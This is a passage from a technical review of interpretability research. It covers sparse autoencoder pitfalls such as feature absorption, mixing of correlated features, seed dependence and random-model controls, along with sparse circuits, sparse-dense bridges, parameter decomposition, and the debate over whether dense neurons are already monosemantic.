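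Heimersheim has elsewhere described sparse transformers as a possible proof of concept for understandable language modelling, and these results fit that modest description. The 15 per cent for the Python model and the 0.4 per cent for Pythia can't be compared directly, because Python has a small set of keywords that are easy to write rules for and the Pile is far more varied. The two story models are easier to compare because they learned from the same text, but they differ in width, since Drori gave the sparse models many more possible connections to compensate for the zeros. The controls also didn't include an untrained sparse network, so some of the single-token rules may come from the sparse wiring alone.

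## Experiments with sparse activations

Few people have tested weight-sparse models so far. Researchers have studied sparse activations for longer, and have found several ways that limiting activity can produce units that look like concepts but describe the model inaccurately.

### Softmax Linear Units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons monosemantic by changing the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax over the layer:

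$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} .$$

Strong inputs therefore suppress weaker ones. For example, the input vectors $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ have equal length, but SoLU turns the first into about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$ and the second into $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. A concept that occupies one neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three-quarters of it.

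SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary model 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU restored almost all of the lost performance.

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to understand, some of the researchers inspected 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes. They did not know which model a neuron came from, and had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 35 per cent of neurons in the ordinary models and about 60 per cent in the SoLU models. In the largest models, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33 and 42 per cent. With 60 neurons per model, this last difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

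The LayerNorm also let the model get around the restriction. As in Drori's pruned circuits, normalisation can amplify a weak signal, so when no neuron is strongly active, a concept spread across many neurons can return to full size after SoLU has shrunk it. One of the researchers looked for this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After the LayerNorm, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but Elhage and colleagues suspect that many features the model needs were hidden in small activations, where they may be harder to study than in an ordinary model.

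This weakens the result of the blinded test, which used only the strongest activations. In a later note, the researchers say they have become more pessimistic about that measure, especially for models designed to have clear strong activations.

### Absorption: when one active unit is cheaper than two

SAEs leave the model alone and apply the limit to a second network. For an activation vector $x$, a standard SAE minimises

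$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i ,$$

where $f_i \ge 0$ is the strength of unit $i$, $d_i$ is its learned direction and $\lambda$ is the price of activity. Researchers call the units latents and the set of directions a dictionary. Newer TopK SAEs have no price and keep only the $k$ largest strengths. Neither version has a term for meaning, so training finds a cheap description of the activations, which may or may not use the model's concepts.

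Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, $a$ and $d$. Every dog is an animal, so the activation is $a + d$ for a dog and $a$ for any other animal. Two dictionaries can rebuild both vectors exactly:

| | Separate latents | Absorbed latent |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | $a$ | $a$ |
| Direction of latent 2 | $d$ | $a + d$ |
| Strengths on a cat | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
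| Strengths on a dog | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Total activity on a dog | 2 | 1 |

In the second dictionary, latent 1 must stay inactive on dogs. It can do this by reading the direction $a - d$, because $(a - d)\cdot(a + d) = 0$. If 5 per cent of inputs are dogs and 20 per cent are other animals, the average activity is 0.30 with separate latents and 0.25 with the absorbed one. Many SAEs require directions of length 1, in which case latent 2 needs a strength of 1.41 on dogs and the average is 0.27, still below 0.30. A person who looked at the strongest examples of latent 1 would label it "animal", even though it does not activate on dogs.

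Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that this saving exists whenever one feature never occurs without another. They also trained an SAE on artificial data with four features. It recovered all four when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether this happens in language models using a property with a known answer, the first letter of a word. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" but does not activate on the word "short", where a latent for "short" activates instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for the letter, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the letter information. Ablating the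 "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. Ablating it no longer had a significant effect after they removed its component along the letter direction.

The model can spell "short", so the gap in the "starts with S" latent is an artefact of the SAE. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably understates the problem because it counts only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent activates in its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents absorb the feature.

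### Wrong features at the wrong sparsity

Absorption needs one concept to imply another, but too tight a limit on the number of active latents can also mix concepts that merely tend to occur together. Suppose "lightning" and "thunder" have perpendicular directions $l$ and $t$ of length 1, and that 80 per cent of passages with thunder also have lightning. If the SAE may use only one latent at a time, a correct dictionary reconstructs $l + t$ as either $l$ or $t$, with a squared error of 1. It makes no error on thunder alone, so its average error on passages with thunder is 0.8.

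If we replace the thunder latent with one that points halfway between the two directions, the SAE rebuilds $l + t$ exactly. On thunder alone it gives $0.5\,l + 0.5\,t$, with a squared error of 0.5. Lightning alone still has its own latent, so the average error falls to $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The change makes the SAE much more accurate but removes its only latent for thunder.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in trained SAEs. Their main artificial data set has 50 correlated features, of which 11 are active on average. An SAE with an average of 11 active latents learned all the features correctly. With only 5, every latent was affected, but the SAE's squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the true dictionary under the same limit. With 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures of features. They also prove that when the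 limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it. In a smaller test, an SAE that started at the correct solution drifted away when its limit was 1.8 active latents instead of the true 2.

Negative correlations also cause mixing. If two topics rarely occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a "French poetry" latent might contain some negative "Harry Potter". Researchers often rank SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents, which would favour the mixed dictionary over the true one.

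Nobody knows the true number for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by training SAEs at many sparsity levels and measuring how much the learned directions overlap, since mixing makes them overlap more. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap began to rise sharply below roughly 200 active latents per token. SAEs near that level also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks in which a classifier must recognise a concept from a few latents. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. The estimate is rough, because for some layers the overlap hardly changes over a wide range. In the first-letter experiments, the cleanest latents appeared at about 25 to 100 active latents per token. Those experiments used different SAEs, but the two results suggest one setting may not suit every concept.

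### Dictionaries that disagree

When researchers enlarge an SAE's dictionary, its latents often split into more specific ones. If SAEs recovered a model's own features, enlarging the dictionary should eventually stop changing what they find. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a capital "L" and another for those starting with a small "l". They see no harm in this kind of splitting, since both latents are easy to recognise and a researcher may want either the general category or the two specific ones. But it means the number of "concepts" depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

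Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the latents of a large SAE are indivisible. They trained a second SAE on the first one's learned directions and found that many of these directions break down into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. In an example from related work, a latent for "Einstein" breaks down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Using another technique, Leask and colleagues also showed that the lists of features are incomplete. They recommend that researchers look for another way to find basic units or choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

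The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same MLP layer of Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 latents, using the same text in the same order. They paired the latents across the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once by reading direction and once by writing direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent were shared, although 0.7 allows the directions to differ by about 45 degrees. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 per cent.

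Training more SAEs reduced the share of latents without a counterpart only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Unshared latents had lower label scores on average, but some were very easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had no close match in the SAE it was compared with.

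SAEs trained with a penalty on activity were more consistent with one another than TopK SAEs were. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with such a penalty found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. But more data may not fully solve the problem, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that SAEs can function alike without learning reproducible features.

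Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way, among many, to divide up the activations. The Supreme Court latent illustrates why a readable label does not establish that a unit is basic to the model. The label may describe a real pattern in the activations even though another equally good SAE divides them differently.

### Readable labels for an untrained model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether readable latents require a trained model. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised copies of each model. In some copies, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. In others, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest, or used the weights from before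 training.

A 70-billion-parameter language model wrote labels for 100 latents sampled from each SAE. The same model was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used each label to predict whether the latent was active on those tokens. In the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the randomised copies as for the trained model. They were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

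The control suggests that the readable latents come from the input. Each word still enters a random transformer as the same vector every time, and random layers don't erase that information. An SAE can therefore find a latent for a particular word, and a label such as "the word 'though'" will predict that latent's activity very well. Heap and colleagues also show with small artificial examples that random layers can preserve sparse structure in their inputs, and perhaps strengthen it, but they don't establish which effect matters more in transformers.

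They did find a difference in how many distinct tokens a latent responds to. They measured this using entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent that is active on one token and 3 bits for one equally active on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. It tended to be lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way.

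High average label scores therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. The result doesn't imply that SAEs on trained models find only trivial features, a reading Heap and colleagues reject. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues did find that label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and a study of chess models found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues accept both results. They note that their own scores separated trained from random models better when the models were small, and argue that chess differs from language because useful ideas in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

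Researchers have since put less trust in label scores alone. *AbsTopK* (2025), a study of SAEs whose latents can be positive or negative, omits automated labelling from its evaluation because others had questioned the reliability of such labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemantic and redundant latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) focuses on the comparison with random baselines.

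### Sparse connections between features

A list of features doesn't show how a model computes one from another. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use SAE latents as the nodes of a circuit and select those that causally affect a behaviour. They prefer latents because neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic, although *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds compact circuits in ordinary neurons.

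An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. Replacing the activation with the SAE's version would let errors build up and change the model's output. Marks and colleagues therefore add the missing part back as an error term. This keeps the model's behaviour intact, but leaves part of the computation in a component that has no label.

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the labels were useful. In a method called SHIFT, a person reads the features that a classifier depends on and ablates those that seem irrelevant to its task. For example, if a classifier meant to recognise professions from short biographies has learned to rely on gender, the person would remove the gender features and keep those about work. They report that SHIFT makes classifiers generalise better. This is stronger evidence for the labels than a high score, because wrong labels would lead people to remove the wrong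 features. They also found thousands of circuits automatically, for behaviours that nobody had chosen in advance.

Absorption makes such circuits larger than they should be. A circuit for "starts with D" might need the main latent for that letter and separate latents for "dog", "desk" and every other word whose latent has absorbed the "starts with D" feature.

Marks and colleagues look for a small set of connections after training the SAEs. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, make sparse connections part of the training. They train one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, then consider the function that leads from the first SAE's latents through the MLP to the second SAE's latents. The Jacobian of this function is a table of slopes:

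$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial\,(\text{output latent } i)}{\partial\,(\text{input latent } j)} .$$

If raising the input latent for "opening quote" by 0.1 raises the output latent for "inside a string" by 0.3, the entry for that pair is 3. An entry of zero means a small change in the input latent has no effect on the output latent. The SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately while keeping as many entries as possible near zero. Each SAE keeps only $k$ latents active per token, so at most $k^2$ entries can be nonzero, regardless of dictionary size. With $k = 32$, that is 1,024 entries, which makes the calculation practical.

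This is the SAE method closest to weight sparsity, because it is also meant to give each unit few inputs and outputs. But the slopes of a nonlinear function change with its input, so two latents may be unconnected on one token and strongly connected on another, whereas a zero weight stays zero on every text.

### Which faults could carry over to sparse weights

A weight-sparse model is trained to predict text, without a second network to reconstruct its activations. If a unit labelled "animal" did not activate for dogs, that would be how the model works, and only the label would be wrong. All of the model's computation passes through its own units, so there is also no unlabelled error term.

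The incentive for absorption should be weaker too. Suppose three later units use "animal". If the "dog" unit feeds the "animal" unit, dogs need only one extra edge, because the edges from "animal" to the later units already exist for cats and horses. If "dog" instead takes over the role of "animal" on dogs, it needs its own edge to each of the three later units. A limit on edges therefore favours the ordinary hierarchy. But Gao and colleagues also limit activations, which favours absorption, so some incentive may remain.

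Mixing correlated concepts is a more serious possibility. The exact calculation for thunder and lightning depends on a reconstruction error, which these models don't have, but prediction error could have a similar effect. If two concepts usually occur together and call for similar predictions, a model with too few edges may predict almost as well using one unit for both. That unit would be a real part of the model but have no simple human meaning, as would a unit that merges unrelated concepts to save edges. Comparing models by pretraining loss and circuit size would not reveal this, just as comparing SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity doesn't.

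In one respect, the SAE results support OpenAI's training method, which starts with a dense model and makes it sparse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with too many active latents and gradually reduced them to the right number, the SAE still learned the correct features. When they started with too few and increased them, it never fully recovered. However, the SAE stopped at the right number, and nobody knows whether 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 is above or below the right number for a language model.

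Sparse language models trained from different seeds could also learn different units, since their loss has many local minima, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain the differences between SAEs. When two SAEs trained on the same model learn different features, at least one of them is incomplete. But sparse language models with different units are separate models, and each one's units may accurately reflect its own computation.

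Feature splitting is likely to occur in sparse models too, because it doesn't depend on SAEs. Elhage and colleagues saw it in ordinary neurons as their SoLU models grew. For example, a larger model had several neurons for particular hexadecimal characters where a small one had a single neuron for hexadecimal text. Widening a sparse model may likewise make its units narrower as well as cleaner.

The random-transformer control is another reason to test the single-token rules for weights on an untrained sparse network. Removing a weight from an untrained model should be about as likely to improve predictions as to worsen them, so a fair control would have to score rules differently, by how much predictions change in either direction.

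The hidden features in SoLU models suggest that small activations can carry information that is easy to miss. OpenAI's models set the smallest activations at each node location to zero, which removes many of the weak values that could hide features, but RMSNorm can still enlarge those that remain. Gao and colleagues examined both weak and strong activations for the nodes of the string-closing circuit. Doing the same for a random sample of nodes would show whether the weak activations fit the same labels as the strong ones.

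## Evidence from ordinary dense models

Weight-sparse models need so much computation that they are unlikely to replace ordinary ones. Their circuits matter mainly if dense models work in a similar way. The evidence for this is so far indirect, such as the finding that the dilution attack also fools dense models. Since October 2026, researchers have also disagreed about whether the neurons of large dense models already match concepts so well that there is no need to make the models sparse.

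### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues tried to connect dense and weight-sparse models directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a "bridge" before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. The encoder is a linear map followed by AbsTopK and the decoder is a linear map, so a bridge amounts to an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual channels.

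Training combines three kinds of loss:

1. The sparse model has to predict the training text, as usual.
2. The encoder has to predict the sparse activations from the dense ones, and the decoder the dense activations from the sparse ones, with a small squared error.
3. Hybrid runs have to give nearly the same predictions as the dense model. In a hybrid run, the program starts with one model, converts its activations at a bridge, and finishes with the other model.

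The hybrid runs guard against conversions that are accurate on average but lose information the model needs. If the type of quote accounted for only 1 per cent of the variation in the dense activations, a decoder could ignore it and still have an error of about 1 per cent, but the dense model would then close many strings with the wrong quote mark.

A bridge also carries interventions from one model to the other. Let $s$ be the sparse model's activations, $D$ the decoder's matrix and $D_c$ its column for channel $c$. Changing that channel by $\delta$ changes the decoded activations by

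$$D(s + \delta e_c) - Ds = \delta D_c ,$$

where $e_c$ is 1 at channel $c$ and 0 elsewhere. If a quote-type channel is $+2$ in a double-quoted string and $-2$ in a single-quoted one, switching the type means $\delta = -4$. If the column begins $(0.5, -0.25, 0.1, \ldots)$, the dense activations change by $(-2, 1, -0.4, \ldots)$. One channel of the sparse model thus corresponds to a direction spread over many channels of the dense one.

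Gao and colleagues tested this on two tasks, using the same four-layer dense model for both and a different four-layer sparse model for each. In the first test, they gave the dense model a double-quoted string. Just before the sparse model's last attention layer, they changed its quote-type channel to resemble that of a single-quoted string. They then converted this change for the dense model and added it there. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

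The second task is to write a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. Just before its last MLP layer, the sparse model has a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines starting with "if", "while" or "except", which should all end in a colon. Gao and colleagues took code ending in `return True` and moved this channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than for quotes. They interpret this as a partial edit of the dense model's representation. Part of the signal for a new line may already have been in the residual stream before the edit, or the dense model may also use other directions.

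These tests show that a concept found in a sparse circuit can have a usable direction in a dense model. Getting the direction from a circuit node is useful because nobody has to collect labelled examples of the concept. But the tests don't show that the dense model computes the quote type with the same two neurons and one attention head. A decoder could find a quote-type direction in any dense model that stores the type linearly, whatever circuit produced it. A more direct test of whether the dense model relies on the direction would be to remove it and check whether the model can still close strings.

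The sparse model was also trained together with the dense one, so some of their resemblance comes from the joint training. This isn't a problem for explaining one particular dense model, but it weakens the evidence that sparse models trained on their own, like those in the case studies, have the same circuits as dense models.

For large models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text about a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal. This would take far less computation, but the sparse model would explain much less of the dense one.

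### Splitting trained weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for simple structure in the dense weights. It writes a trained weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, $W = C_1 + C_2 + \ldots$, chosen so that only a few matter on any one input. Braun and colleagues introduced an attribution-based version in 2025. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a stochastic version later that year, which Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, presented as *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*. The 2026 version, described earlier, uses an adversary to select components.

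The components don't need sparse weights. For example,

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}
= \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
+ \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .
$$

On the input $(1, 1)$, the first component gives $(2, 2)$ and the second gives $(0, 0)$. On $(1, -1)$, the first gives $(0, 0)$ and the second gives $(2, -2)$. If these are the only inputs, each uses one component. Splitting the matrix by channel instead would leave only two nonzero weights, but each input would use both components.

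Limiting the number of nonzero weights favours the split by channel, while limiting the number of components in use favours the split along the diagonals. If the model's two concepts lie along the diagonals, parameter decomposition finds them and weight sparsity doesn't. But this depends on a good estimate of which components matter, and in the 2026 version a second trained function selects them for each input. Part of a component's apparent role may therefore come from this function, much as part of an SAE latent's role can come from the SAE.

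### Sparse factors for existing weights

The Sparse Weight Decomposition of Yan and colleagues limits the number of connections, as OpenAI does, but after training. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, so each unit between them reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs.

An exact factorisation is easy to find but doesn't give sparse connections. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small connects 768 residual channels to 3,072 neurons. A singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to factor a matrix exactly, turns it into 768 units, each connected to all 3,840 inputs and outputs. Yan and colleagues accept a small error in return for fewer connections, and look for the factors that minimise

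$$\mathbb{E}_h \lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B ,$$

where $h$ ranges over activations collected from a small amount of real text. Using real activations directs the errors to places where they do little harm. If one input channel usually has a value of 10 and another a value of 0.1, an error of 0.1 in a weight on the first adds 1 to the squared output error, while the same error on the second adds 0.0001. Finding the best factors exactly is computationally intractable, so the program alternates between improving $A$ and improving $B$.

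Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small, in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and in Qwen3.5-27B. They compared the results with those from transcoders and the 2026 version of parameter decomposition. To make the comparison fair, they compared circuits only when the replacements' average losses differed by at most 0.001. The original form of parameter decomposition didn't reach the required accuracy on single matrices, so they used a modified version for the circuits.

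To find a circuit, the researchers ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task and kept the top $k$. They then used mean ablation to test whether the circuit was sufficient and necessary, measuring the margin between the scores of right and wrong answers. Across the models and tasks, the sparse factors reached the same targets with fewer edges and units than the other methods, and needed less than 1 per cent as much data. Exact dense factorisations did not have the same advantage, so the advantage comes from the sparse connections rather than from factoring the matrix. Another version uses no text and fits the factors to the weights alone.

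If the results hold up, much of the reduction in edges doesn't require training a sparse model from the start. The sparsity is less extreme, though. If the factors of GPT-2 Small's matrix had half as many nonzero entries as the original, each of the 3,072 units would still have 384 connections on average. The means also come from examples of the task, which makes a circuit look more complete than it would if they were averaged over all the training text, as in OpenAI's procedure.

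More basically, sufficiency, necessity and edge counts don't measure whether the units have a meaning. Many pairs of sparse matrices have nearly the same product, and the objective doesn't select for pairs whose units match concepts. A fair comparison with OpenAI's models would require labeling a random sample of these units on new text and checking the labels by ablation.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

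*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora and colleagues) presents evidence that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. A circuit made of neurons therefore doesn't need more units than one made of SAE latents, so the SAE may be unnecessary. This challenges the assumption, shared by all of these methods, that the neurons of a dense model are a poor place to start.

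The method traces circuits with gradients. Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". If a neuron's activation is 3, and a small increase in that activation raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by 0.2 times the increase, the neuron's estimated contribution is $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. A single backward pass gives this estimate for every neuron, which takes far less computation than ablating them one by one. The estimates are approximate because the effect of changing an activation may not be proportional to the size of the change.

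About 100 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement. A second task takes two steps, from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, such as from Dallas to Texas to Austin. This is a useful test because the prompt never mentions the state, so a circuit for the task should contain neurons that represent it.

A circuit of 100 neurons is small for a large model, but it has far more connections than OpenAI's circuits. In a model with 4,096 residual channels, each neuron reads from and writes to practically all of them. Someone can list and label the 100 neurons, but can't trace their connections by hand the way Gao and colleagues traced the nine edges of the string-closing circuit. Li and Subramani's results, described earlier, also suggest that the neurons that matter in a dense model often change from one example of a task to the next.

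### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata makes the much broader claim that most neurons in modern networks have one understandable function, and that the well-known examples of superposition were misread. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, earlier co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made these examples famous, and started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically.

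His best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The V-shape label therefore accounts for responses that "cats and cars" does not. According to HeadTopics, Cammarata clarified in a revision of 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

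Cammarata also withdraws the example that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, a circuit in which the network seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

He proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition. During training, a neuron starts with one pattern and adds others related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic, even though each pattern is related to the one before it.

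If a network runs out of neurons, superposition would put unrelated concepts together because they rarely interfere, whereas generalisation would merge similar ones. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that designers had introduced for other reasons, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

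The toy models of superposition are consistent with this result. In the basic experiments, the features occurred independently, so the networks had no related ones to merge. When Elhage, Hume and colleagues used correlated features, networks with too few dimensions sometimes merged them into one direction. Real data contain both related and unrelated concepts, and a network could merge related ones first and still represent some rare, unrelated ones in superposition. Finding out how often this happens requires counting cases.

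### Counting neurons with one job

Cammarata's main count is of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a dense language model. In many recent models, an MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of the same residual channels, passes one of them (the "gate") through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. If the gate input is 3 and the other sum is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the other sum is $-2$, the activation is about $-5.7$, so the neuron writes the same vector to the residual stream with the opposite sign. Each sign is a pole, and Cammarata counts the two poles separately.

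In preliminary audits, roughly 90 per cent of the poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. One neuron in OpenAI's sparse Python model, mentioned earlier, is strongly negative on `sorted` and strongly positive on `for`. It has two clean poles but is polysemantic under the usual definition. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have two clean poles, and many of those would still have two different functions. It is reasonable to treat the signs separately, since they have opposite effects on the stream, but the 90 per cent figure does not mean that 90 per cent of neurons are monosemantic.

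In 2023, Cammarata and others at OpenAI found only about 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, or about 1.7 per cent. Hindustan Times reports that by 2026 Cammarata thought about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. The sampling error for 500 neurons is about 2 percentage points and the network hasn't changed, so the difference comes from the tools and the standard used to judge the neurons.

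In the 2023 project, one language model wrote a label for a neuron and another used the label to predict the neuron's activations. The neuron counted as interpretable only if the predictions were accurate. The newer figure counts neurons that appear to have one main meaning. A neuron can have one meaning and still fail the older test if its label is poor, or if the label is right but can't be used to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word. Some of the increase comes from language models writing much better labels than they did in 2023, but measuring how much would require applying one standard to both sets of labels. The jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent is even less informative because the two figures also come from different models, and thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that they are not directly comparable.

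Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on several choices, especially how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak activations gives it more meanings, though related ones. When he examined some samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He regards any single score as a rough indication, and thinks the reason two things share a neuron matters more than the number of neurons with exactly one meaning.

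### Objections to a loose standard

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks its definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and says several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

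The worry is that an inventive enough person or language model can find a common theme in almost any set of examples. Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words. That explanation is convincing because, if it were wrong, the decoded and translated text would probably not have contained "pr" words. A label like "sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out well", which is close to another of his labels, is much harder to check because many passages could fit it.

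A simple control would measure how loose the standard is. It would mix the strongest examples of two randomly chosen neurons, present them as if they came from one, and have the same labelling program judge whether this invented neuron has one main job. If 5 per cent of such mixtures passed, the 90 per cent figure would be impressive. If 60 per cent passed, most of that figure could reflect the program's ability to find a common theme in unrelated examples.

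Nanda's second objection, as reported by Hindustan Times, is that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a harmful plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Neither label would reveal this, even if both were correct, because the meaning depends on the combination.

Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's don't necessarily conflict, since researchers could label most neurons in a network and still understand almost none of what they compute together.

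### The technical follow-up

In November, Goodfire responded to the demand for stronger evidence with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, which raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. This partly answers the concern that weak activations hide other meanings, since the model depends on them much less than on the strong ones.

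The researchers also grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than by whether the texts that activate it are about the same thing. Most neurons had only one such group, or "mode", or had one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. The paper concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on what one considers a single concept.

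Finally, they tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is easy because the model only has to tell passages about Colorado, for example, from text on unrelated subjects, not from passages about Utah. Accuracy of 95 per cent can also mean many false alarms. If a neuron is active on 1 passage in 1,000 and the model correctly classifies 95 per cent of both active and inactive passages, fewer than 2 per cent of the passages it picks out will activate the neuron.

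In a second, harder test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, token by token. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The result is better evidence than a label score because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The test resembles the recovery score for single weights, but it allows richer descriptions and covers only strong activations, so its result isn't comparable with the 0.4 per cent of weights in Pythia-70m that have a robust rule. A neuron can also have a clear role even if none of its thousands of input weights has one.

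inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the first result holds for other models. The study covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measures how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
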